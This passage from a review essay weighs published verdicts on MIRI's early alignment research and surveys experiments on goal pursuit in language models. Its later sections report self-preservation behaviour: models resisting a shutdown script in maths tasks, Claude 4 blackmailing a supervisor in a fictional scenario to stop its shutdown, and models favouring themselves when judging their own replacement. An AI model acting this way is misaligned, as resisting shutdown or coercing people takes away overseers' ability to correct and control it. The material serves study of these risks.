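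Even then, ten years is a short period for judging theory. Ke and colleagues found many papers that became influential more than 50 years after publication, including a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson that was rarely cited for over a century. A small readership in 2026 therefore can't prove that logical induction is useless. But most papers reach their citation peak early and then decline, so the chance that a particular paper will be recognized late is a weak defense of it.

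## Published verdicts on the early research, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, a number of people have judged the early alignment research in essays, a book and arguments about that book. Each verdict has a date, assumes a threat model and applies a standard of success. These three things often explain the verdict as well as anything in the research does. Some writers had found something new about the research, such as a flaw in an argument, while others based their verdicts only on the arrival of a new kind of AI.

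### GPT-4 and the problem of specifying values

The dispute with the most detailed record concerns an early claim that it is hard to tell an AI system what people value. In October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) distinguished three achievements that readers had conflated. The first is an AI system that understands human values, meaning that it can predict what people would approve of. The second is a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The third is an AI system that cares about human values and acts on them.

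Barnett agreed that MIRI's writers had always expected a highly capable AI to understand human values, and had always thought it would be hard to make it care about them. But he thought they had also expected it to be hard to get a function that rates plans by those values, and that GPT-4 came close to providing one. For example, a hospital robot clearing a corridor might consider pushing a patient's bed into a cold stairwell. A programmer writing the robot's goal by hand would have had to think of cold stairwells in advance. With GPT-4, the robot can describe each plan in words, ask for a rating from 0 to 10, and drop any plan that scores below 7. People can inspect the ratings, which matters because a system that understood human values but lied or kept silent could not be used this way. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about its own ratings. He set the bar for the ratings at "about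 as good as humans" and concluded that MIRI's staff should now expect alignment to be somewhat easier than they had thought.

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human values because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and a detailed target is harder to hit than a simple one. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, a usable part but not the missing one that keeps the machine from working. Another defender explained that prediction should come more easily than good preferences because training corrects false beliefs when they lead to bad predictions. Bad preferences need not make a system any worse at astrophysics.

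Other commenters argued about whether consulting GPT-4 solves anything. One pointed out that a programmer could just as easily write "phone a stranger and ask what's good", and nobody thinks that would solve part of the alignment problem. The reply was that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could run inside the system and assess every step of its reasoning. That advantage improves the advice but doesn't make the system follow it.

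A more technical objection concerned which goals training tends to produce. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. In a system with little knowledge of the world, describing "do what people value" might take 1,000 bits and "do what makes people press thumbs-up" 990. In a system with extensive knowledge, which already represents both ideas, the descriptions might shrink to 30 bits and 20. The difference is 10 bits in both cases, so the thumbs-up goal is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as likely. If both goals score equally well in training, better understanding by itself doesn't make training more likely to produce the right one. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real network. Barnett's optimism would have some support if greater knowledge shortened the description of human values more than descriptions of the alternatives.

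### Checking the dispute against the early texts

The early text that both sides discussed most is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a story about a magic device called the "Outcome Pump". The device makes any outcome its user specifies more likely, but it takes no instructions in English. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building shows the device her photograph and sets it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck instead. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

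In May 2024 he added a note protesting that people were misrepresenting the essay. He wrote that the example contains no AI and that the essay is about how complicated human values are, which matters for what an AI would have to want. The 2007 text supports him on the main point, since it describes a safe genie as one that shares the user's criteria for judging outcomes. A note written 17 years later adds little to that evidence. But the disaster in the story happens because the user has no way to give the device his criteria. The user could now do so by connecting a language model such as GPT-4 to the pump and having it rate each outcome.

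The pump would then search for the outcomes the language model rates highest, including ones that only look good to the model. Soares similarly replied to Barnett that specifying values had always meant finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimizes for them, not answering questions such as what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. One commenter thought Barnett used "human values" to mean roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI used it to mean what people would want after a great deal of idealized reflection, which neither GPT-4 nor a random person can report.

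*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) supports parts of both accounts. It says that a system smart enough to work out its makers' intentions will not necessarily act on them, and that the makers must deliberately build it to do so. It also says that specifying values by hand is "difficult if not impossible". In 2023 Soares defended his record by quoting a sentence that makes the first point, which he attributed to the paper's abstract. The sentence is not in the abstract of the 2015 technical report, but the report's introduction makes the same point in similar words.

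Soares proposed in 2015 that the system learn values from labelled examples, much as programmers train a system to recognize cats because they can't write a rule for it. Barnett concluded in 2023 that the complexity of values mainly shows that an AI must learn them, which is close to where Soares had begun. One remaining problem, according to Soares, was that the examples would leave many questions open, and the system might not know which to ask. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and ask whether a happy-looking figure needs a brain only long after its programmers had lost interest. GPT-4 could answer that question without asking anyone, so this problem looks easier than it did in 2015.

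But Soares had also considered a system whose model of humans was good enough to answer such questions. He wrote that the hard part would then be designing the system to use that knowledge in exactly the right way. Barnett's critics defended much the same position eight years later, which is good evidence that they had not made it up after GPT-4.

Barnett's best evidence is a talk Soares gave in 2017. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He said the critical work was mostly designing a good way to learn values and making sure the system actually optimizes what it has learned. In 2023 he estimated that choosing what to optimize for was less than a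 fifth of the problem. The early texts therefore support Barnett's claim that MIRI treated specification as a serious difficulty in its own right, but not the cruder claim, which Barnett rejected, that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people.

The expected order of events changed most. A reader who reviewed Barnett's post a year or so later recalled that people had always known a superintelligence could work out human values, but had assumed that by then it would be too late for this to help. GPT-4 could produce an approximation of those values while it was still too weak to be very dangerous. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, conceded in the dispute that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such good language ability so early, before AI could match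 humans at science in general. This forecasting error counts against them whoever is right about the rest. Its importance for safety depends on whether developers can use the weaker system's judgment to control a stronger one.

A year later, Barnett narrowed his verdict. He remembered many people around 2015 expecting an AI to follow its assigned goal rigidly and too literally. He called that worry misguided "when applied to the behavior of current LLMs" (large language models), because they usually do what their users mean. His claim is well supported for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it leaves open what happens when developers train a model heavily on results.

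The two sides also wanted different things from a value function because they feared different kinds of AI. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, and doubts that they would try to overthrow human institutions by force. In that world, a judge as good as an ordinary person may be good enough. MIRI expected a system powerful enough to exploit any error in the judge. Barnett asked for a prediction that might distinguish the two views, such as something people can do that models still couldn't do in 2028. Soares replied that if a model trained only on text up to 1990 were asked what superintelligent machines should do, he did not expect it to suggest something like having them work out what people would want on reflection. He admitted that this tested the relevant ability only tangentially.

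### Counting possible goals

In March 2024, Alex Turner published "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong" (x-risk is existential risk). His main target was a *counting argument*, which holds that training will probably produce a network that behaves well in training while secretly pursuing other goals, because there are far more possible networks of this kind than sincerely well-behaved ones. Turner answered that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never learn anything useful. Suppose a network learns to label 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs, and its developers then show it 20 new ones. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, ways to label the new photographs, and only one is entirely correct. If training picked at random among all the labellings that fit the first 1,000, the network would do no better than chance on the new ones. Real networks do much better, so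 counting the possibilities is a poor guide to what training produces.

This flaw is in the argument itself, so it would matter whatever kind of AI developers were building. But researchers developed the counting argument in this form mostly after 2018. It bears on the earlier research through the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein distinguished two versions of this thesis in their May 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, which compared the classic arguments with language models. The modest version is only that a clever system won't automatically be good, while the stronger one treats the system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Very few possible goals leave room for human survival, so a bad outcome is almost certain if the stronger version is true.

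The photographs count against the stronger version, and so do language models, since a system that learns by imitating people is more likely to end up with goals like theirs than one whose goals are drawn at random. The modest version is consistent with both. Turner also limited his conclusion to models that learn to predict text and then receive light training on human feedback. He explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and developers have since done a great deal of that training. His essay can therefore be entirely right and still have little bearing on the agents of 2026.

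Salib and Goldstein also described two objections that were not based on language models. In 2024, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's claims about instrumental convergence and found "grains of truth" in them, but not enough to make catastrophe the default outcome. Salib had argued that an AI might not want to build a more capable successor, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals.

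Salib's argument against the classic picture of runaway self-improvement draws on one of the more abstract parts of MIRI's early research. It depends on the problem of how a system can trust a smarter successor, which MIRI's 2014 agenda called Vingean reflection. MIRI studied the problem because nobody had a solution. The argument also assumes that the AI wants to protect its current goals, as Bostrom had claimed in 2003. If someone solved the problem, or if an AI didn't mind the risk, this reason for an AI not to improve itself would disappear.

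In the commentary's own threat model, even AIs with broadly human goals might fight people over scarce resources, since people already fight each other over them. Salib and Goldstein proposed letting capable AIs make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that they gain more from cooperating than from fighting. Proofs about shutdown or logical uncertainty contribute little to this legal project, so a reader who adopts the threat model will rate their relevance low even without having read them.

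### MIRI's verdict on its own chances

MIRI reached a gloomier conclusion about technical research, though its view of the danger changed little. In April 2022, in a post about dying "with dignity", Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. He thought it very unlikely that the field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had made governments and the public more willing to discuss the risk, and MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Later that year it parted ways with its agent foundations team.

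Bourgon judged the research by whether it could produce results in time. Work can fail that test even if it addresses the right problem and makes steady progress, because the deadline depends on how fast other people build AI. MIRI's change of strategy is still some evidence about the research, since MIRI knew the work better than anyone and had strong reasons to view it favorably. It is weaker evidence about agent foundations, because Bourgon was pessimistic about the whole field, including the machine-learning work that critics had preferred in 2016. One commenter complained that MIRI would probably have little influence on politics and would discourage people who might have done useful technical work.

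Yudkowsky and Soares then put their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The book describes a familiar danger, an AI much smarter than people that gets rid of them in pursuing its own goals. The explanation of where those goals come from has changed. Soares's 2015 paper began with a machine that acts as programmed, but whose program doesn't fit what people intended. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as grown, through training that nobody fully understands, and argue that its makers won't get the goals they train for. They now put most of the blame on the training process instead of the specification. This is threat-model drift within the work of a single group, and it fits Barnett's complaint about a change of emphasis.

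Clara Collier reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk* in "More Was Possible". She objected that the book's argument still depended on a sudden leap in AI ability, which would give people only one chance to get alignment right, and that Yudkowsky and Soares did little to defend this assumption. If AI improves gradually, she argued, people can learn from weaker systems before facing dangerous ones. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in "Contra Collier on IABIED" that the argument doesn't require a leap. Even if progress is gradual, he argued, some AI will eventually be the first that can overpower humanity, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on it.

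Harms's reply preserves the conclusion but makes it less certain. Gradual progress provides more warnings, more chances to test methods and more time for governments to act, so the probability of catastrophe should depend partly on how fast progress is. Collier's objection concerns how the catastrophe would unfold. It doesn't affect the mathematics of corrigibility, which would be useful whether progress is fast or gradual.

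### Prosaic AI as a forecast and as a strategy

The most favourable recent verdict on agent foundations is in *What just happened?* (Ngo, August 2026). Ngo spent years at the companies that instead pursued practical research on neural networks. He looks back on the shift towards that research, and in particular on Paul Christiano's idea that developers might reach "prosaic AGI" by scaling up existing methods. Ngo thinks the idea has succeeded as a forecast, because AI is now much closer to general intelligence and no deep new theory of intelligence was needed to get there. He also credits Christiano with having been right, against Yudkowsky, that progress would be fairly gradual.

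Christiano had concluded from the forecast that researchers should work out how to align systems of this kind. Ngo doesn't think the success of the forecast vindicates this strategy. He blames part of the confusion on the phrase "prosaic AI alignment", which can mean the alignment of prosaic AI or the alignment of AI by prosaic methods. Developers might build an AI without understanding intelligence and then need that understanding to align it, just as engineers can build an aircraft largely by trial and error and still need a theory of metal fatigue to stop it from breaking up in the air. According to Ngo, both Christiano and MIRI had overlooked this possibility because they thought of a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch. He is now enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks.

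This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the success of language models that agent foundations was a mistake, but it doesn't show that the theory will work. The aircraft example is persuasive because metal fatigue affects real wings and engineers can measure it. Agent foundations has not yet produced a comparable result about a trained network.

Ngo bases much of his case on what happened to the practical research. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a step towards supervising systems more capable than people. Ngo says that researchers rarely took the next step, while the technique helped turn language models into popular products. In one OpenAI test, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. Christiano has argued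 that the technique mattered little for ChatGPT, because training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results.

MIRI's critics in 2016 asked whether research would help to align future systems. Ngo also asks whether it sped up AI, and whether the people doing it were honest with themselves about that. He isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. Agent foundations does well by his standard partly because it produced so little that anybody could use. One commenter objected that a powerful new theory of intelligence would presumably help people build AI as well as align it. Ngo agreed that his argument had a gap, and said he had intuitions about why theory favours safety but hadn't yet set them out.

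Another commenter suggested a simpler explanation for the poor record of practical alignment work. Making AI more capable may have been much easier than making it safe, in which case the imbalance wouldn't prove that anyone had chosen badly. To show that someone had, Ngo would need to describe a feasible alternative with better results. Such alternatives are hard to see, however, because verdicts based on visible effects miss decisions to keep ideas private. A researcher at ACS, a group that studies agents made up of other agents, recalled that in early 2023 its members had discussed giving language models space to write out their reasoning. They kept quiet about such ideas to avoid speeding up AI. The group got almost no credit for its restraint, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

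Several people who commented on Ngo's series doubted his hopes for agent foundations. One had joined the field very early and contributed the main idea behind one of its papers on cooperation between programs. He thought the subject had little to do with aligning the AI that companies are now developing, and described it as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. Another thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any neat theory would have to rest on wildly unrealistic assumptions.

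Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. His answer has the same weakness as Soares's historical examples from 2015, because it lists subjects where somebody did find a simple theory, although Ngo accepted that some fields have stayed messy. A commenter gave a better defence, noting that few people have ever tried to find such a theory, compared with the effort that has gone into deep learning. The lack of results from a few dozen people is only weak evidence that no such theory exists, though it is also a reason to doubt that a group that small will find one soon.

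### How the verdicts moved

The table lists the verdicts by date. Its last column separates evidence about the research from evidence that a different kind of AI had arrived.

| Verdict | Threat model assumed | Standard of success | New evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, April 2022: humanity won't solve alignment | Superintelligence that kills everyone | A working solution in time | About research: too little progress across the field |
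| Barnett, October 2023: specifying values is easier than MIRI said | An AI that follows a flawed goal too literally | Whether the early claims about difficulty hold up | A new kind of AI (GPT-4), compared with early texts |
| Bourgon for MIRI, January 2024: research is unlikely to succeed in time | Loss of control to AI smarter than humans | A working solution in time | About research: progress too slow. Also a change in public opinion |
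| Turner, March 2024: many arguments for catastrophe are wrong | A language model that schemes without any training as an agent | Sound arguments | About an argument: counting goals doesn't predict what training finds |
| Salib and Goldstein for AI Frontiers, May 2025: the classic arguments are partly out of date | Human-like AIs that compete with people | Fit with current systems | Mostly a new kind of AI, plus two philosophical objections |
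| Collier, September 2025: the case for doom needs a leap it doesn't defend | AI that improves gradually | A complete argument | About an argument: a missing step. Also gradual progress in AI |
| Ngo, August 2026: the forecast of prosaic AI was right, the strategy unproven | AI built from neural networks and hurried along by safety researchers | Deep understanding, without speeding up AI | About research: what the practical work led to |
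| Early contributor to agent foundations, 2026: little connection with present AI | Systems that companies are now developing | Use in aligning those systems | None, beyond experience of the field |

These writers judged the threat model, the pace of progress or the fit with current AI. None of them reported an error in a theorem from the early research, or tested one of its methods and found that it failed. The technical work has therefore received much less scrutiny since 2022 than the number of verdicts suggests. No one has examined it more closely than Open Philanthropy's reviewers did in 2016.

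Writers had different AI systems in mind at different times. Barnett was thinking of a chatbot that does what it is told. By May 2025, Salib and Goldstein were worried that training on correct answers might undo some of the good effects of imitation. The reputation of the 2014 agenda could fall and rise with these changes, without anyone proving or disproving anything in it. But the changes do not explain every verdict. MIRI became more pessimistic about its research while its view of the danger stayed largely the same, and Turner's objection to counting arguments would have been just as good in 2014.

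Eight verdicts are too few to establish a trend, and most come from a single community whose members read and answer one another. Several of the writers were judging themselves or their former colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares were defending their own papers, Salib cited his own work, and Ngo had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. When Ngo revisited an old post that criticized the alignment community's closeness to AI companies, he was horrified to find that he had voted it down, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. Admissions that go against a writer's interest deserve more weight. These include Bensinger's concession about language ability, MIRI's loss of confidence in research, and the early contributor's doubts about a field he loves.

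Memory is also a problem. In a review of Barnett's post, one reader argued that someone who first reads Yudkowsky's old essays in 2024 knows what is in them better than someone who read them in 2008, and better than Yudkowsky himself. Ngo complains that almost none of the field's most influential figures, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, have written a retrospective on what they got right and wrong.

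## Experiments on goal pursuit in language models

Most of the verdicts from 2022 to 2026 relied on general impressions of how current AI systems behave. The explicit utility maximizer of the early research combined several traits that a real system could have separately, so experimenters can test those impressions one trait at a time. For example, an AI system that dispatches vans for a courier company has *coherent preferences* if it ranks the possible results of a day's work without contradicting itself. It behaves *instrumentally* if it blocks a software update because the update would interrupt its deliveries. It engages in *specification gaming* if the company scores it on the number of parcels marked "delivered" and it marks parcels that are still in the van.

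A dispatcher with a perfectly consistent ranking might accept every update, and one that cheats on its score might have no consistent ranking. Evidence for one of these traits is therefore weak evidence for the others.

### Choices that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for coherent preferences in 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question offered two outcomes and asked the model to answer with the letter of the one it would prefer. Because answers can depend on which option comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

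They then searched for a utility function that would explain the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Suppose property rights for AIs have a mean of 1, the parrot has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the model should choose property rights about 76% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances of all the outcomes until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible. If no setting matches well, the model's choices don't form a ranking.

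The match improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed the kind of cycle that let a trader exploit the warehouse system, compared with 25% expected from coin flips. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

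Another experiment tested whether models value some situations as means to an end. Suppose one starting situation leads to a good ending 70% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 1, the bad one 0, and nothing else matters, the starting situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Across 20 scenarios, the utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models were using knowledge of which situations tend to lead to which endings.

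The models' preferences only partly match the early forecasts. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongly held preferences had reversed, much as Bostrom and Omohundro expected of agents that protect their goals. But larger models also tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not grow with size. Mazeika and colleagues noted that a low rating for a future with reversed preferences does not show that a model would resist the reversal.

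### What a forced choice leaves out

These results resolve part of the theoretical dispute about coherence, but the question format limits how much. For example, a model that must answer with one letter can't express one of Elliott Thornley's preferential gaps. A model with a gap and a model that is exactly indifferent might both split their answers evenly. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answers shift. The larger models were more decisive, which suggests fewer gaps, though they also had to choose an option.

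How an experimenter asks can also change what a model appears to value. GPT-4o's choices suggested that it was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that the model may deny any such preference if asked outright. They took this as a sign that large numbers of comparisons can uncover hidden values. A critic could equally conclude that the model has no settled view and answers different kinds of question differently. Choosing between these readings requires knowing which answer, if either, predicts what the model does when lives are at stake.

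Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, doubt that such answers predict much, and they name utility engineering among the methods they criticize. In their example, a model at an AI company is due to be replaced tomorrow. A questionnaire explains the situation in three short paragraphs and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. A deployed agent would instead see one cheerful email about the upgrade among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip. It would have to notice that the email matters, think of copying itself without any suggestion, and do it with real tools. The questionnaire requires none of these steps, but it relies on the model to report accurately what it would do.

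This is an argument against trusting the questionnaire, because a model that agrees or refuses to copy itself on paper might act differently in practice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and treat the question as open. Mazeika's group found that a simple calculation on a model's internal activity could recover its utilities, so the ranking is more than an artefact of the answer format. But a model trained on a lot of text about what people want could also store such a ranking without using it to choose its actions.

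### Consistent and erratic failures

An agent that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether the failures of language models look like the pursuit of a goal. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the average error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{Incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

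Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose two coding agents repeatedly attempt the same ten bugs, each checked by a pass-or-fail test, and both fail 20% of their tests overall. One agent always fails on the same two bugs, so its errors are all bias and its incoherence is 0. The other has a 20% chance of failing on each bug in any attempt. A test with failure rate *p* contributes *p* to the error, *p*² to the squared bias and *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, so this agent's incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is 0.16/0.2, or 80%.

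Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on difficult science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Long reasoning could be a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning or actions than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were more incoherent even though both groups had similar success rates.

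In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, with a lot of noise. Rising incoherence doesn't always mean more erratic behavior, because the measure also depends on bias. If the erratic coding agent improves so that each test fails 20% of the time instead of 40%, its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.16, but its incoherence rises from 60% to 80% because its bias falls faster. A model whose incoherence rises may therefore have become less erratic in absolute terms. This can't explain the difference between long and short attempts, where success rates were nearly the same.

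Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to move there consistently. The researchers concluded that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

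That conclusion depends on the kind of task Hägele's group studied. Every task they used to measure bias had a clear target, such as a correct answer or a set of passing tests, and they thought the models' training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They split bias into a part where the model departs from its training objective and a part where that objective departs from what people intended. As models improve, the variance and the first kind of bias may both shrink, but the second kind would remain because a better learner fits a bad objective more closely. The results are therefore evidence against expecting current models to pursue a stray goal steadily through a long task. They offer little reassurance about cases where a developer rewards the wrong thing, a problem the group named as a growing priority.

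Incoherence may also be easier to reduce than the trend suggests. Averaging the answers from several attempts cut the variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent can't send an email several times and average the results, but it can check a draft before sending. Companies want agents that finish long jobs, so they have a commercial reason to train for this kind of correction. If the training works, it will make agents more reliable whether their objectives are good or bad.

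Mazeika's and Hägele's findings conflict less than they seem to. A utility function fitted to thousands of choices describes a model's average tendencies, and the fitting method allows for variation in single answers. A model can have a clear average ranking of 500 outcomes and still act incoherently during one long attempt to repair software. The early threat model required both a stable ranking and the ability to act on it for a long time.

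### Instrumental behaviour at different stages of training

If training on results makes models more goal-directed, instrumental behaviour should become more common during that training. Yufei He and colleagues raised this possibility in "Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer" (2025) and compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning with models tuned on human feedback. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that test for six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people.

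Comparing finished models from different developers can't isolate the effect of the training method, because such models also differ in size, data and safety training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The model learned first by imitating example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and then through reinforcement learning in which a program checked its answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The researchers gave it the same 76 tasks at 16 points in this training. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses as a check.

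| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

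The model showed less instrumental behaviour at the end of reinforcement learning than at the start. Between the imitation stage and the final model, the behaviour stopped on 13 tasks and appeared on 3. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested it only at those two stages. These results contradict the prediction that more reinforcement learning always means more instrumental behaviour.

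The evidence for the temporary rise is weaker than the evidence for the final fall. At the peak, the two judges agreed on only 55% of the responses, little better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The fall may also have a technical explanation. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). If later versions of the model produced longer reasoning, more of their responses might have ended before reaching a plan that a judge could mark as instrumental.

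The wording of the tasks also matters. One prompt tells the model that influential climate sceptics may disrupt a conference it is organizing, and asks about steps that "humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes something underhand in response may just be following the prompt. Alparslan and colleagues labelled the prompts by framing, which explained about 15% of the variation in scores. They also tried to remove the effect of harmful wording mathematically, but the average score at every stage was the same to three decimal places. That would also happen if the procedure could not change the averages, so this check adds little.

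The training in this study rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems. Alparslan and colleagues pointed out that a maths problem offers little incentive to acquire resources or stay switched on. Defenders of the early threat model mostly worry about training on long real-world tasks, where money, access and continued operation would help. The results are therefore better evidence about the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models than about the kind that produces agents.

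### Tests of whether models accept shutdown

Shutdown experiments give models a task to carry out rather than asking them to describe something. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the one he considers most comprehensive, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they received a message saying that using the command again would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

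At that point, nobody had told the models that accepting shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left resistance at 67%. Resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

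Thorstad also reports a follow-up in which DeepMind's interpretability team explicitly told three leading models that they could comply with the shutdown by asking for the next problem as usual. Resistance disappeared, even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. In another variation, the shutdown came only after the models had finished the task, and again they complied every time. The timing should have made less difference if the models had been pursuing survival for its own sake, so the simplest explanation is that they were trying to finish the maths.

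Defenders of the classic argument reply that instrumental convergence predicts this, since Omohundro's argument never required a separate desire to survive. Even if no goal lasted from one session to the next, a model could work out in each new task that interference would keep it from finishing, and each session would then produce an agent that tends to resist interference. Critics respond that if a goal comes from the operator's instructions, those instructions can also limit it. If telling the model that "shutdown comes first" reliably works, the operator has a powerful tool that could cause accidents but has no purpose of its own.

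The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many conflicts instructions can cover. A developer can foresee a conflict over shutdown and write an instruction about it, but nobody can list every other harmful shortcut in advance. Penalizing the cleaning robot for broken vases had the same problem. The experiments show that a clear instruction usually settles the conflict it mentions, but they don't test conflicts that nobody thought to mention.

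Thorstad adds that the experiment involved no serious harm, that it was one study of one task, and that after clarification the problem was mostly confined to Grok 4. In a more dramatic experiment that did involve harm, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models fictional company emails from which they could work out that a supervisor planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Uuk and colleagues count this study, which tested 16 models, as weak evidence of self-preservation. The scenario made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal, and some models justified their actions by citing their value to the company. Uuk and colleagues also point out that neither of the two self-preservation studies they reviewed tested for subtler behaviour, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources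 well in advance.

### A model that judges its own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid both leading questions and a model's trained denials. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points better on standard tests. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice with the same test scores, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted a scenario as showing self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system and switching when it played the new one.

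Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without extended reasoning. Models playing the old system often brought up switching costs that were not in the scenario, then dismissed those costs when playing the new one. The effect was strongest when the two systems had nearly the same scores, so that either recommendation was easy to defend.

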